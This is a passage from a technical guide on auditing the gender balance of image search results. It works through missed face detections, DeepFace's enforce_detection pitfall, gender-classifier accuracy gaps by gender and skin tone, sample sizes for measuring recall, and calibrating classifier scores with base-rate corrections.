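The simplest way to narrow the range is to have people label a random sample of the missed images. Suppose they label 200 of the 1,331 and see women in 94, or 47%. The margin of error for this figure is about seven percentage points either way. Since the missed images are only 23% of the total, this adds just 1.6 points of uncertainty to the overall share:

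0.772 × 40% + 0.228 × 47% = 41.6%, give or take 1.6 points

A sample of 200 images narrows the range from 23 points to about three, and takes 600 answers if three people label each image. Even a sample of 50 would narrow it to about six points. This range covers only the missed faces, and the classifier's mistakes on the other 4,494 images add further error. For results by occupation, there is little reason to sample, because the dataset has an average of 14 missed images per occupation and people can label all of them.

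Mehrotra and Celis removed the images without a gender label, but an auditor who starts from raw search results will find empty kitchens and pictures of tools among the images with no face. These should be left out of the calculation because they make the bounds wider than necessary. Labellers should therefore be able to answer "no person" as well as "cannot tell".

A program that detects whole people, like the one Girrbach and colleagues ran on LAION-400M, can do part of this sorting and also find people facing away from the camera. Human viewers can tell a lot from a person's body. In *FACET* (2023), annotators could determine the perceived gender of all but 72 of the 10,857 people whose whole outline was marked.

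Software may label gender less accurately when no face is visible. If it has learned to associate uniforms with men, for example, it will replace missing data with a systematic error. The hand-labelled sample of missed images is a good test for this because it consists of the people the person boxes are supposed to help classify.

### When every image seems to have a face

All of these repairs depend on knowing which images had no face. DeepFace hides this when its enforce_detection option is off, which is a common setting. The option is on by default and stops the program with an error if the detector finds no face. Users who process thousands of images often find this inconvenient, and the error message includes a suggestion to switch the option off.

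In DeepFace's source code, switching off the `enforce_detection` option makes the program return the entire image as the "face" when the detector finds nothing, with a box as large as the picture and a confidence of 0. DeepFace's tests include a plain black square of 224 by 224 pixels, for which the program returns a "face" of the same size. The gender classifier then receives the whole picture and labels it as a man or a woman, whether it shows a masked welder or an empty workshop.

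With this setting, the software reports a face in every image, even a picture of a brick wall. Gupta and Brown (2026) used it in *Newer Is Not Fairer* and report that faces were detected in all 8,100 of their generated images, which means little unless they also checked the confidence values. Counting the results with a confidence of 0 takes one line of code and gives the number of images in which the detector found no face. A researcher can also leave the option on, catch the error and record the image as missing.

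## Choosing and testing a gender classifier

In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) ran two free gender classifiers on the same computer-generated portraits of women. DeepFace labelled 51% of the portraits correctly, and FairFace 97%. A poorly chosen classifier can therefore mislabel far more women than a face detector misses. Published accuracy figures are a poor guide to choosing one, because they depend on the test pictures as much as on the classifier.

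### The network in the running example

Mehrotra and Celis used a gender classifier that Rothe, Timofte and Van Gool released with *IMDB-WIKI*, their collection of celebrity photos. It is a version of VGG-16, a convolutional network from Oxford University with sixteen layers of adjustable weights. Thirteen of these layers apply 3-by-3 filters. After every two or three of them, a step called max-pooling keeps only the highest value in each 2-by-2 block, which halves the width and height of the grid of values. By the end of the fifth pooling step, a 224-by-224-pixel image of a face has become a 7-by-7 grid with 512 values at each position. The last three layers combine these values into 4,096 numbers, then another 4,096, and finally two, one for "female" and one for "male".

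A formula called softmax turns the two outputs into scores that add up to 1. If the outputs are *a* for "female" and *b* for "male", then

score for "woman" = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

This gives the same result as the earlier formula, with *z* equal to *a* − *b*. A face with outputs of 1.0 for "female" and 3.6 for "male" gets 0.07 for "woman" and 0.93 for "man", like the plumber in the earlier example.

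Rothe and colleagues started with a network that had already learned to recognise objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, so its filters already responded to edges, textures and shapes. They then continued training it on faces. Wolfram's *Gender Prediction VGG-16 Trained on IMDB-WIKI Data* lists 134,268,738 parameters for the finished network. Only 8,194 of them are in the final layer, which has 4,096 weights and one constant for each of the two answers. The rest compute the features that the final layer combines, and nobody can tell what those features are by reading the parameters.

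Rothe and colleagues collected the photos, date of birth and gender from the profiles of the 100,000 most popular actors on the film website IMDb. They did the same for people with Wikipedia pages. This gave them 523,051 faces, 460,723 from IMDb and 62,328 from Wikipedia.

The gender labels come from the profiles, not from people looking at the faces. This assumes that a photo with a single face shows the person the profile is about. Some photos must show somebody else, and many are film stills, in which an actor may be in costume. Stated gender can also differ from perceived gender, but the two usually agree, so the choice of people is probably a bigger problem. Film stars in publicity photos tend to be groomed and well lit, and the women often wear make-up. A network trained to tell actresses from actors may be less accurate on other people, such as a welder on a building site.

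The released network is meant for face crops with a 40% margin, which is presumably why Mehrotra and Celis extended their boxes by that amount. But Rothe and colleagues measured the margin from a different face detector's boxes. If one detector's boxes are tighter, the crops will differ even with the same nominal margin.

### Other classifiers to choose from

FairFace is both a dataset and a model trained on it. The dataset contains 108,501 photos from Flickr, and its makers aimed to balance seven racial groups (Krishnan, Almadan and Rattani, 2020, *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups*). Women make up 47% of the training photos. InsightFace and DeepFace are open-source toolkits. They may be popular more because they are easy to install than because they are accurate.

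Commercial services such as Amazon Rekognition, Face++, Kairos and Luxand return a label for an uploaded image, but customers cannot inspect the training data, and a company can change or withdraw its model at any time. Owens, Freiburger and colleagues, in *Face the Facts*, wanted to retest the services from earlier research but found that Microsoft and IBM no longer offered their gender classifiers to the public. An audit that relies on a commercial service should record the date and keep the raw output, because it may be impossible to repeat.

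CLIP is a model trained on captioned images to convert an image and a matching text into similar lists of numbers. It can classify gender without special training. The user writes two descriptions, such as "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a man", and the program picks the one whose numbers are closer to the image's. Vision-language models, such as those Girrbach and colleagues used on LAION-400M, can also answer "unclear", but they need more computation and often return no score.

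A description of the training data is of limited help in choosing a classifier. For Pew Research Center's *The challenges of using machine learning to identify gender in images* (2019), researchers trained more than 2,000 models with the same basic design and compared eight training sets of equal size, each half women and half men. Seven of the sets each came from a single photo collection, and the eighth mixed all seven. On test photos from all the collections, the model trained on the mixed set was right 87% of the time and the others between 74% and 82%. The mixed set had an advantage because it resembled the test photos. A classifier for search results would similarly benefit from training photos that look like search results.

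Pew's researchers could not easily explain why some of the single collections worked better than others. Training on equal numbers of women and men evidently does not guarantee equal error rates. Every training set was half women, but six of the eight models were more accurate for men and two for women.

### Unequal errors since *Gender Shades*

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) made these inequalities widely known. They tested the gender classifiers of Microsoft, IBM and Face++ on photos of 1,270 people from African and European countries, grouped by skin tone with a dermatologist's help. All three services did worst on darker-skinned women. Krishnan and colleagues put the accuracy gaps at roughly 24 to 36 percentage points, depending on the company. That software is no longer in use, so an audit today should not use these figures as error rates.

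Krishnan and colleagues examined whether differences in accuracy between groups came from the design of the networks or the balance of the training data. They trained five networks, including two VGG networks and ResNet-50, on FairFace photos and tested them on other photos from the same dataset. Most of the networks were right about 91% of the time. ResNet-50 was more accurate for men than for women in every racial group, while the two VGG networks were more accurate for women in every group except Black people. All five were least accurate for Black women, averaging 74.9%, even though the training set contained about as many Black women as Black men.

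Owens and colleagues tested four systems on 1,492 portraits from psychology research between December 2022 and May 2023. The people in the photos had stated their own gender and race, and all had neutral expressions. The overall accuracy figures below are the published ones. Owens and colleagues show the split by gender only as a chart, but it can be worked out from their totals and test statistics:

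| System | Everyone | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFace | 72.5% | 51.3% | 99.2% |
| Face++ | 93.2% | 87.8% | 100% |
| Kairos | 96.3% | 95.7% | 97.1% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 98.4% | 97.8% | 99.1% |

The differences in accuracy between women and men are statistically significant for DeepFace and Face++ but not for Kairos and Rekognition. Black women had the lowest accuracy in all four systems. DeepFace labelled only 20.2% of them correctly, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. Kairos correctly labelled 164 of 180 Black women (91%) and 145 of 151 Black men (96%).

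These portraits are easier to classify than most search results because they are sharp and show no helmets or second faces, so even Rekognition's 98% is probably too optimistic for photos of firefighters. The test used self-identified gender as its standard, which can differ from the gender viewers perceive, but that difference is very unlikely to explain why DeepFace labelled half of the women's photos as men.

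### A test on search results

In *Has CEO Gender Bias Really Been Fixed?* (2022), Feng and Shah compared classifiers on the kind of images that an audit uses. They collected more than 18,000 images from four search engines but compared the classifiers on at most 4,000 of them, up to 200 Google results for each of 20 queries. The queries were ten occupations, with and without the words "United States". Three Mechanical Turk workers labelled each image. Feng and Shah then ran Amazon Rekognition, Luxand, Face++, Microsoft Azure and DeepFace on the images and compared each classifier's share of women for each query with the share from the workers' labels.

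Only Rekognition was acceptable, and only for queries where it detected a face in more than half of the images. For those queries, its estimate of the share of women differed from the estimate based on human labels by less than 15%. This difference is apparently relative to the human estimate, which would mean an error of less than three percentage points for a query with 20% women and less than twelve for one with 80%.

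Feng and Shah therefore used Rekognition to label the images for queries with faces in at least half of the results, and had people label the rest. This is a sensible use of a small budget, because missing faces could cause the most error in the queries that go to people. The cut-off of one half comes from the same 20 queries on which they tested it, so other researchers should check it on their own queries.

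The study's comparison of shares is less demanding than a check of each image's label, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose people see 40 women and 60 men in 100 images. A classifier that labels 12 of the women male and 12 of the men female still gives a share of exactly 40% women, although its recall for women is only 70%. The study is therefore good evidence that Rekognition can measure the share of women for many queries, but weaker evidence that it is suitable for re-ranking, which needs the right label on each image.

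### Two tests of DeepFace in 2026

In *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026) report 92.7% accuracy for DeepFace, 99.7% for FairFace and 99.9% for CLIP. Their DeepFace figure is hard to reconcile at first with the 51% that Doh and colleagues found, because both studies used computer-generated faces and counted a label as correct if it matched the gender in the text prompt.

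Doh and colleagues used two versions of Stable Diffusion, a program that makes images from text. With each version they generated 200 portraits of women and 200 of men in each of three racial groups, using prompts such as "Front photo of a Black woman", and cropped the pictures to the face. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön used FLUX.1-Dev and a larger version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 to generate pictures of groups of two to four people of the same gender and race. They dropped every picture in which a detector did not find the right number of faces, which left 1,832 faces.

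| Test pictures | Classifier | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doh and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | DeepFace | 51.1% | 99.6% | 75.4% |
| | FairFace | 96.8% | 98.9% | 97.9% |
| Doh and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | DeepFace | 76.5% | 100% | 88.3% |
| | FairFace | 99.8% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön | DeepFace | not given | not given | 92.7% |
| | FairFace | not given | not given | 99.7% |

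Much of the contrast disappears in the last column. The 51.1% is recall for women alone, while the 92.7% covers both men and women, and DeepFace's near-perfect results for men raise the average. If half of Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön's faces were women's and DeepFace made no errors on the men, its recall for women was about 85%. In the other study, its recall for women was 76.5% on the most similar pictures, which came from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

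Much of the remaining difference comes from the pictures themselves. Doh and colleagues found that the newer Stable Diffusion generates younger, more polished faces, and that its women look more like the faces it generates for the word "attractive". The older version's faces varied more in age and make-up. DeepFace seems to recognise women better when they look conventionally feminine. Dropping pictures with the wrong number of faces may also have removed some that were harder to classify.

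Some errors could come from the image generator. If the prompt asks for a woman and the generator draws someone who looks like a man, a classifier's "male" label counts as an error even though any viewer would agree with it. This cannot explain most of DeepFace's errors, because FairFace labelled 96.8% of the same women correctly. DeepFace also did poorly on real portraits, where its recall for women was 51.3%, almost the same as on the pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1.

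To see what this would do to an audit, suppose that DeepFace had the same recall on the Occupations dataset, where people see 41.6% women. The measured share of women would be

0.416 × 0.511 + 0.584 × 0.004 = 21.5%

With FairFace's recall on the same pictures, the measured share of women would be 40.9%. An auditor using DeepFace could report half the true share of women in the results and wrongly blame the search engine for the shortfall.

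DeepFace's errors nearly all go in one direction, which suggests that its dividing line between the two categories is in the wrong place. If women still tend to get higher scores for "woman" than men do, calibration can recover some of the lost accuracy. FairFace is the better starting point among the free face classifiers, but tests on generated portraits don't measure how well it works on search results. For InsightFace, Doh and colleagues report 80.9% recall for women on the older pictures, but their separate figures for Asian, Black and White women average only 62%. One of these must be wrong, so the study is not much use for judging InsightFace.

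### Which features affect the label

*How Does a Computer “See” Gender?* (Baronavski and Bell, 2020) describes how Pew's researchers tried to find out which parts of a face their classifier relied on. They divided each photo into a grid of 10 by 10 squares, covered one region at a time and ran the classifier again. If the label changed, they marked the region as important. Pew Research Center's *How does a computer ‘see’ gender?* shows the results for photos of its own staff. Covering the middle of the face sometimes changed the label, but so did covering an ear or part of the forehead. A region that mattered on one face often made no difference on another.

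The method records only changes of label, so its results don't show that the classifier works mainly with ears. Labels are most likely to change when the score is already close to 0.5. On such a face, a small disturbance anywhere can change the label, while a face with a score of 0.99 may keep its label whatever the researcher covers. Covering one region at a time also misses features that appear twice, such as long hair on both sides of the face, because hiding one side leaves the other visible. Recording how far the score moves, and covering several regions together, would better show what the classifier uses.

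Another method is to change only one feature of each image. Krishnan and colleagues describe an experiment by Muthukumar, who altered the skin tone in the *Gender Shades* photos and ran an open-source classifier on the results. The change had little effect on the labels. This suggests that the classifier's errors on darker-skinned women came mainly from features that vary with skin colour, rather than from skin colour itself. Krishnan (2025), in *Leveraging Text Guidance for Enhancing Demographic Fairness in Gender Classification*, cites research that points to age, hair length and facial hair. Krishnan and colleagues hypothesise that differences in bone structure make Black women's faces harder to separate from Black men's.

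Owens and colleagues blended the faces that each system had labelled correctly and incorrectly into composite portraits. The Black women whom the systems had labelled male looked darker-skinned on average. This does not necessarily contradict Muthukumar, because a composite shows every feature the misclassified women had in common, whether or not it caused the error.

Expression and grooming appear to affect accuracy a great deal. When Doh and colleagues added "happy" to the prompt for the older Stable Diffusion model, DeepFace labelled 68.7% of the women correctly, compared with 11.3% when they added "unhappy". FairFace still labelled 91.3% of the "unhappy" women correctly. These women frown in the older model's pictures, and in the newer model's pictures they also look older and wear less make-up, so the experiment does not show how much each feature contributes.

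This could bias an audit of occupations. Pictures of receptionists are often stock photos of smiling people with their hair visible, whereas pictures of miners are more likely to show a serious face under a helmet. If a classifier misses more women in the second kind of picture, the audit will report male-dominated jobs as more male than they look to viewers. A single error rate for the whole dataset would not show this difference between occupations.

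### A test on the actual queries

To find out how a classifier performs on a set of search results, an auditor needs to test it on a random sample of them. The sample should come from the same queries, search engine and period as the audit, and should be spread over all the queries. An auditor learns less from a hundred results for "nurse" than from one result for each of a hundred occupations, because pictures from the same query tend to resemble each other. Copies of the same photo should count once.

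People then label the perceived gender and skin tone of the person in each image, without seeing the classifier's output. The auditor runs the images through the same face detector, crop and classifier as the rest, and calculates recall separately for women and men with lighter and darker skin. As Pew Research Center points out, a classifier with an accuracy of 76% may be right for 93% of men and only 60% of women.

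The sample has to be large enough for the smallest group. If the recall is *r* and the auditor wants to know it to within a margin *m* in 95% of such samples, the group needs about

n = 1.96² × r × (1 − r) / m²

images. For a recall of about 90% and a margin of five percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.0025, or 139 images. A lower recall needs more: 246 images at 80% and 385 at 50%. Since the recall is unknown beforehand, a pilot with 50 images per group helps to choose the number.

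These are images in each group, and some groups are rare. Mehrotra and Celis's counts for the Occupations dataset show how many results people would have to label to get 139 images of each:

| Group | Images in the dataset | Results to label |
|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 318 of 9,600 | about 4,200 |
| Darker-skinned men | 568 of 9,600 | about 2,350 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1,987 of 9,600 | about 670 |
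| Lighter-skinned men | 2,635 of 9,600 | about 510 |

A sample of 700 images would be enough for lighter-skinned people but would contain only about 23 darker-skinned women. These figures are also correct only if the detector finds every face. If it misses 23% of them, as it did in the running example, the required sample rises from 4,200 images to about 5,400.

Three answers for each of 4,200 images would cost $126 before fees at the rate Feng and Shah paid, one cent per answer, and about $500 at the rate in Otterbacher and colleagues' pilot. An auditor can save money by having one person search all the images for the rare group and collecting the other two answers only for the images this person picks out. The classifier must not pick the images, because if the auditor tests only images it has labelled female, its measured recall for women will be 100% whatever its real quality.

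The formula is unreliable when there are hardly any errors. If a classifier is right on all 50 images of a group, the formula gives a margin of zero, but a classifier with a recall of 94% would also get all 50 right about one time in twenty. In such cases the auditor should use a Wilson interval, which gives reasonable margins near 100% and is available in most statistical software.

Comparing two groups takes more images than measuring one. With 139 images in each group and a recall of about 90%, the margin of error for the difference is seven percentage points. Reducing it to five takes 277 images per group. For darker-skinned women, this means labelling about 8,400 of the 9,600 results, so labelling them all would take little extra work. Measuring recall separately for each occupation is not feasible, since the dataset has only three or four darker-skinned women per occupation. Combining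 similar occupations, such as all those in which people wear helmets or masks, is more realistic.

Choosing between two classifiers takes fewer images, because both can label the same ones. Only the images they disagree on affect the comparison. Suppose that on 139 images of women, FairFace alone is right on 15 and Rekognition alone is right on four. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 2% of the time, so the auditor has fairly good evidence for preferring FairFace on these queries.

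## Turning classifier scores into probabilities

An auditor who has collected a sample of human-labelled images to measure recall can also use it to calibrate the classifier's scores. The resulting probabilities are reliable only for images like those in the sample. In the running example, the images changed between calibration and use, and some of the probabilities were badly wrong.

### What calibration means

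A classifier's scores for "woman" are calibrated if, for every value *p* between 0 and 1,

P(people label the image "woman", given that its score is *p*) = *p*

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) uses a slightly different definition. It considers only the category with the highest score and requires that a fraction *p* of the labels given with confidence *p* be correct. This is convenient with hundreds of categories, but with two it can hide a serious error. Suppose a classifier labels 100 faces "woman" and 100 faces "man", all with a confidence of 0.9, and is right about all of the first hundred and 80 of the second. It is right 90% of the time, so it meets this definition. Yet all of the faces with a score of 0.9 for "woman" are women, as are 20% of those with a score of 0.1. DeepFace's errors were lopsided in this way, so the definition in terms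 of women is safer for gender.

Calibrated scores can be uninformative. If 41.6% of the images show women and a program gives every image a score of 0.416, the scores are perfectly calibrated, but they can't be used to tell which images show women.

### Measuring the gap

Few images have exactly the same score, so researchers group them into bins. Here are invented counts for 1,000 images in five bins:

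| Score for "woman" | Images | Average score | Labelled women | Share of women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 500 | 0.04 | 60 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 80 | 0.30 | 28 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 60 | 0.50 | 33 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 80 | 0.70 | 60 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 280 | 0.96 | 238 | 0.85 | 0.11 |

A *reliability diagram* plots each bin's average score on the horizontal axis and its share of women on the vertical axis. Calibrated scores lie on the diagonal. In this example the leftmost point lies above the diagonal and the rightmost point below it, so the line through the points is flatter than the diagonal. This shape is typical of overconfidence, in which scores are too close to 1 for images labelled as women and too close to 0 for images labelled as men. Guo and colleagues plot confidence in the winning category on the horizontal axis, so overconfidence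 appears as points below the diagonal. They point out that neither version shows how many images are in each bin.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap weighted by the number of images:

ECE = sum over bins of (images in bin / all images) × |share of women − average score|

For the table, this is 0.5 × 0.08 + 0.08 × 0.05 + 0.06 × 0.05 + 0.08 × 0.05 + 0.28 × 0.11 = 0.082, or about eight percentage points. The *maximum calibration error* is the largest single gap, which is 0.11 here.

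Each bin's contribution to ECE is zero or positive, so chance differences add up instead of cancelling. In a bin of 60 images where the true share of women is 50%, even a perfectly calibrated classifier would show an average gap of about 0.05. The gaps in the three middle bins of the table could therefore be due to chance, but those in the two end bins could not. ECE also depends on the choice of bins, because scores that are too high can offset scores that are too low within a wide bin. If an auditor replaces each score with the share of women in its bin and then calculates ECE on the same images, ECE is exactly zero, so a fair check needs labelled images that were not used for calibration.

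### Why the scores are often too extreme

During training, an algorithm adjusts the network to reduce the *log loss*, which for each face is minus the natural logarithm of the score the network gives the correct label. A score of 0.9 adds 0.105 to the loss, and a score of 0.99 adds only 0.010. So even after the network labels every training face correctly, the algorithm can reduce the loss further by making the scores more extreme. A large network can do this for nearly all its training faces, including ambiguous ones. It then gives equally extreme scores to new faces, some of which it labels incorrectly.

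Guo and colleagues saw this happen while training a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photos in 100 categories. Late in training, the network's probabilities for test photos became less believable, as measured by log loss, even as the share of wrong labels fell from 29% to 27%. Its ECE was 12.7%, compared with 4.9% for a five-layer network with a 1990s design. Calibration was worse in deeper networks, wider networks and networks with weaker limits on the size of the weights, though Guo and colleagues do not claim to have shown that these properties caused it.

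Memorising the training data probably does not fully explain overconfidence. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) cites a proof that logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, is overconfident even with few parameters and a large dataset.

Not all networks are overconfident. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that newer designs were both more accurate and better calibrated than older ones. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested three even newer networks on ImageNet and found them underconfident. One of these, ConvNeXt, labelled 86.2% of the photos correctly but had an ECE of 9.4% because its confidence was too low. An older network with 81.8% accuracy had an ECE of 3.8%.

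The VGG-16 network in the running example is closer in design to the ones Guo and colleagues tested, so its scores are probably too extreme. But if an auditor made every classifier's scores less extreme by a fixed amount, an underconfident classifier's scores would get worse. The auditor needs labelled images to tell whether a classifier is overconfident or underconfident.

### Four ways to repair the scores

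All four common methods learn a rule that turns the network's score into a probability, without changing the network. Platt scaling and temperature scaling are easiest to write with *z*, the number that the network converts into the score, which is positive for "woman" and negative for "man". If a program returns only the score *s*, the auditor can recover *z* as ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)), unless the program has rounded *s* to 0 or 1.

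*Histogram binning* gives every image in a bin the share of women that people saw there:

probability = images labelled "woman" in the bin / all images in the bin

In the table above, a face with a score of 0.97 would get a probability of 0.85. The method makes no assumption about the shape of the error, but each bin needs its own labels. A bin where the share is near 50% needs about 96 labelled images for a margin of error of ten percentage points, so 20 bins would need about 1,900 labels even if the images were spread evenly over them. They usually aren't, because neural networks give most faces scores near 0 or 1. This leaves the fewest images in the middle bins, where the probabilities matter most.

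*Isotonic regression* chooses the bins from the data. It finds the step function *f* that minimises the sum of (*f*(score) − label)² without ever falling as the score rises, where the label is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. A program goes through the images in order of score and merges neighbouring groups whenever the share of women drops from one to the next. If 16 of 40 images in one group show women (40%) and 18 of 60 in the next (30%), the program merges them into one group of 100 with a probability of 34%. The method needs many labelled images, because the program can fit a step to a handful of unusual ones.

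*Platt scaling* fits a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* × *z* + *b*)))

A program picks the *a* and *b* that give the lowest log loss on the labelled sample. If *a* is less than 1, the scores become less extreme, and a positive *b* moves all of them towards "woman". A few hundred labels are usually enough because the program has only two numbers to find. But more labels will not help if the true relationship between score and probability doesn't follow a curve of this form.

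*Temperature scaling* has only one number, the temperature *T*:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z* / *T*))

A temperature above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5. The plumber in the earlier example had *z* = −2.6 and so a score of 0.07 for "woman", which a temperature of 2 would raise to 0.21. But no temperature can move a score across 0.5, so every hard label stays the same. This is an advantage for most purposes, but a serious weakness for a classifier like DeepFace, which labelled about half the women in two tests as men. A woman with a score of 0.40 stays below 0.5 at any temperature, while Platt scaling with *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 would give her 0.64.

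| Method | What it fits | Can change hard labels | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram binning | One share per bin | Yes | Thousands for 20 bins |
| Isotonic regression | Steps that never go down | Yes | Usually a thousand or more |
| Platt scaling | *a* and *b* | Yes | A few hundred |
| Temperature scaling | *T* | No | A few hundred or fewer |

Guo and colleagues recommend temperature scaling. On photos of 200 bird species, it cut ECE from 9.2% to 1.9%, compared with 4.3% for histogram binning and 5.2% for isotonic regression. On ImageNet, however, Hekler and colleagues found that a version of isotonic regression consistently beat temperature scaling. Neither result transfers directly to a two-category gender classifier. In Guo and colleagues' only two-category task, sorting sentences from film reviews into positive and negative, all three methods reduced ECE from 6.6% to between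 1.7% and 1.9%. For a face classifier with lopsided errors and a sample of a few hundred images, Platt scaling looks like the best choice.

The labelled images must not come from the classifier's training data, on which its scores are too good, and they must resemble the images that the auditor will later classify. The celebrity photos in IMDB-WIKI fail both conditions for the running example. Hekler and colleagues showed the importance of the second condition by calibrating networks on ordinary ImageNet photos and then applying them to photos damaged by noise, blur and similar effects, at five levels of severity. At the two most severe levels, every calibration method made the calibration of a network called EVA worse. Temperature scaling raised its ECE by 1.8 and 3.4 percentage points. Damaged photos are not a close parallel to a change of search query, but an auditor who calibrates on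 Google's results from 2019 should not expect the same calibration to suit Bing's results today.

### How the running example was calibrated

Mehrotra and Celis used histogram binning, with 20 bins for the "man" score. They calibrated only once, on the 4,494 images with a detected face from all 96 occupations. The average bin has 225 images, but bins in the middle of the score range probably have far fewer. In a bin of 30 images, a 50% share of men has a margin of error of 18 percentage points.

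The paper defines the value of a bin in two conflicting ways. Its text uses the classifier's accuracy in the bin as the probability of a man, while its formula uses the share of images in the bin that people labelled as men. For scores above 0.5 the two are the same, because the classifier labels every image "man" and its accuracy is the share of men. Below 0.5 it labels every image "woman", so its accuracy is the share of women. If 95% of the images in the bin from 0.05 to 0.10 show women, the definition in the text would give each of those women a 95% chance of being a man. The formula correctly gives them 5%.

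Mehrotra and Vishnoi describe the bin value as the share of each gender label, which matches the formula, but they describe the score as the confidence in a predicted gender. Taken literally, this would put faces classified with high confidence as women and as men in the same top bin and give them all the same probability. More likely, both papers binned the score for "man" and used the formula. In each paper, the method that produced the most balanced search results relied on these probabilities, which would be hard to explain if they were reversed or meaningless. Mehrotra and Vishnoi have published their code, so anyone who wants to reuse the numbers can check.

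A more basic objection is that the calibration uses human gender labels for every image, although both papers are about selecting or ranking images when nobody has recorded the gender of the people in them. Mehrotra and Vishnoi openly state that they used the true labels to estimate the probabilities but did not give the labels to the ranking algorithms.

This has little effect in well-filled bins. In a bin with 225 images, each image contributes less than half a percent to the bin's value, so its probability hardly depends on its own label. In a bin with five images, each label makes up a fifth of the value, and the probabilities look better than they would on new images. The probabilities benefit more from the calibration images coming from the same queries, search engine and month as the test images. A search engine could label a sample of its results and calibrate in the same way, but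 it would then apply the probabilities to new images and new queries, and the experiments do not measure how much accuracy it would lose. If all the images in a collection of only 4,494 were already labelled, the labels could be used directly instead of the probabilities.

### When a 50% chance of a man means a man

Both papers calibrated on all the occupations but tested on only 41 of them, the 29 with at least 80% men and the 12 with at least 80% women. Mehrotra and Celis warned that the probabilities might be biased for this subset and described it as a hard case for their method. Mehrotra and Vishnoi checked for this bias and found that, among the images with an estimated 25% to 50% chance of showing a man, people had labelled more than 75% as men.

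This could not happen across all the calibration images, because the share of men in each bin sets the probability. Something must have changed between the full set and the subset. Mehrotra and Vishnoi attribute the failure to calibrating on all the occupations. They don't say why the probabilities were wrong for the subset, but the obvious candidate is a difference in the base rate.

A calibrated probability depends on the base rate. Suppose 1,000 calibration images show 420 women and 580 men, and one score bin contains 42 of the women and 42 of the men. An image in this bin has a 50% chance of showing a woman. The bin holds 10% of all the women and about 7.2% of all the men. If a query returns 1,000 images of 100 women and 900 men, and the same percentages of each gender fall into the bin, it will contain 10 women and about 65 men. The chance that an image in the bin shows a woman is then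 about 13%. The same score now gives a lower probability because men make up a larger share of the images.

The general formula follows from Bayes' rule. The *odds* of a woman are *p* / (1 − *p*), where *p* is the calibrated probability. They are the product of two factors:

*p* / (1 − *p*) = (share of women with this score / share of men with this score) × (*r* / (1 − *r*))

Here *r* is the share of women in the calibration images. If the first factor is the same in the new set, only the second has to be replaced. With *r*′ for the share of women in the new set,

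new odds = old odds × [*r*′ / (1 − *r*′)] / [*r* / (1 − *r*)]

In the example, the old odds are 1 and the new odds are (0.10 / 0.90) / (0.42 / 0.58) = 0.153, which is a probability of 0.153 / 1.153, or 13%.

The correction assumes that women's scores are distributed the same way in both sets, and that men's scores are too. It also needs the share of women in the new set, which is often what the auditor wants to find out, but a rough estimate is useful. If the auditor estimates the share at 15% when it is really 10%, the corrected probability is 20% instead of 13%, which is still far more accurate than 50%.

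### Does the base rate explain the failure?

We can use the formula to test this explanation. In the labelled part of the Occupations dataset, 58.4% of the images show men, so the odds of a man are 1.40. Suppose all the images in question had a 50% chance of showing a man, which is the top of the range and the value most favourable to the explanation. For 75% of them to be men, the odds would have to rise from 1 to 3. The odds of a man in the subset as a whole would then have to be three times 1.40, or 4.2, so about 81% of the subset would have to be men. If the images had an average probability of 37.5%, the middle of the range, the subset would need to be about 88% men.

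The share of men in the subset is probably lower. If its 1,877 images were spread evenly over the 41 occupations, men could make up at most 77% of them, even if the 29 male-dominated occupations showed no women. If men made up 90% of the images in those occupations and 10% in the other 12, their overall share would be 67%. At that base rate, the formula predicts that men would appear in 59% of the images given a 50% chance of showing a man, and in 46% of those given a 37.5% chance. The observed figure was over 75%.

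An uneven spread of images across occupations could raise the share of men, but male-dominated occupations would have to account for about 89% of the images to raise it enough, instead of the 71% expected from their number. The calculation also assumes that the images with a detected face have the same gender split as all the labelled images. If half of the images with a detected face showed men, a subset with 75% men would be enough, but that is still more than the subset is likely to have. So the base rate probably contributed to the failure but did not cause it alone.

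A likely second cause is that the faces differed between occupations. Men with helmets, with beards half hidden by collars or with faces turned to their work may get middling scores, while women in stock photos of receptionists and flight attendants get clear ones. The images with middling scores would then be mostly of men, whatever the overall share of men. To raise the prediction to 75%, the ratio of men's to women's chances of getting such a score would have to be two to four times what it is across all the occupations. That is a large difference, but plausible for a network trained on film stars. The base-rate correction would not fix this, because it assumes there is no such difference. One could test for the difference directly in the dataset by comparing the scores of men in the male-dominated occupations with those of men in the other occupations, and doing the same for women.

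Chance may also have played a part, as Mehrotra and Vishnoi don't report how many images the figure is based on. If there were only 20 and the true share of men was 59%, 16 or more of them would show men about 4% of the time. An error in the binning could also explain the failure. If the code used the classifier's accuracy, as the text of the earlier paper describes, it would have given images in a low-score bin with 30% women a 30% chance of showing a man, when 70% of them showed men. At the subset's base rate, this would come to about 77%. The good ranking results are evidence against such an error, but it fits the failure well enough that the code is worth checking.

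### Calibration within queries and groups

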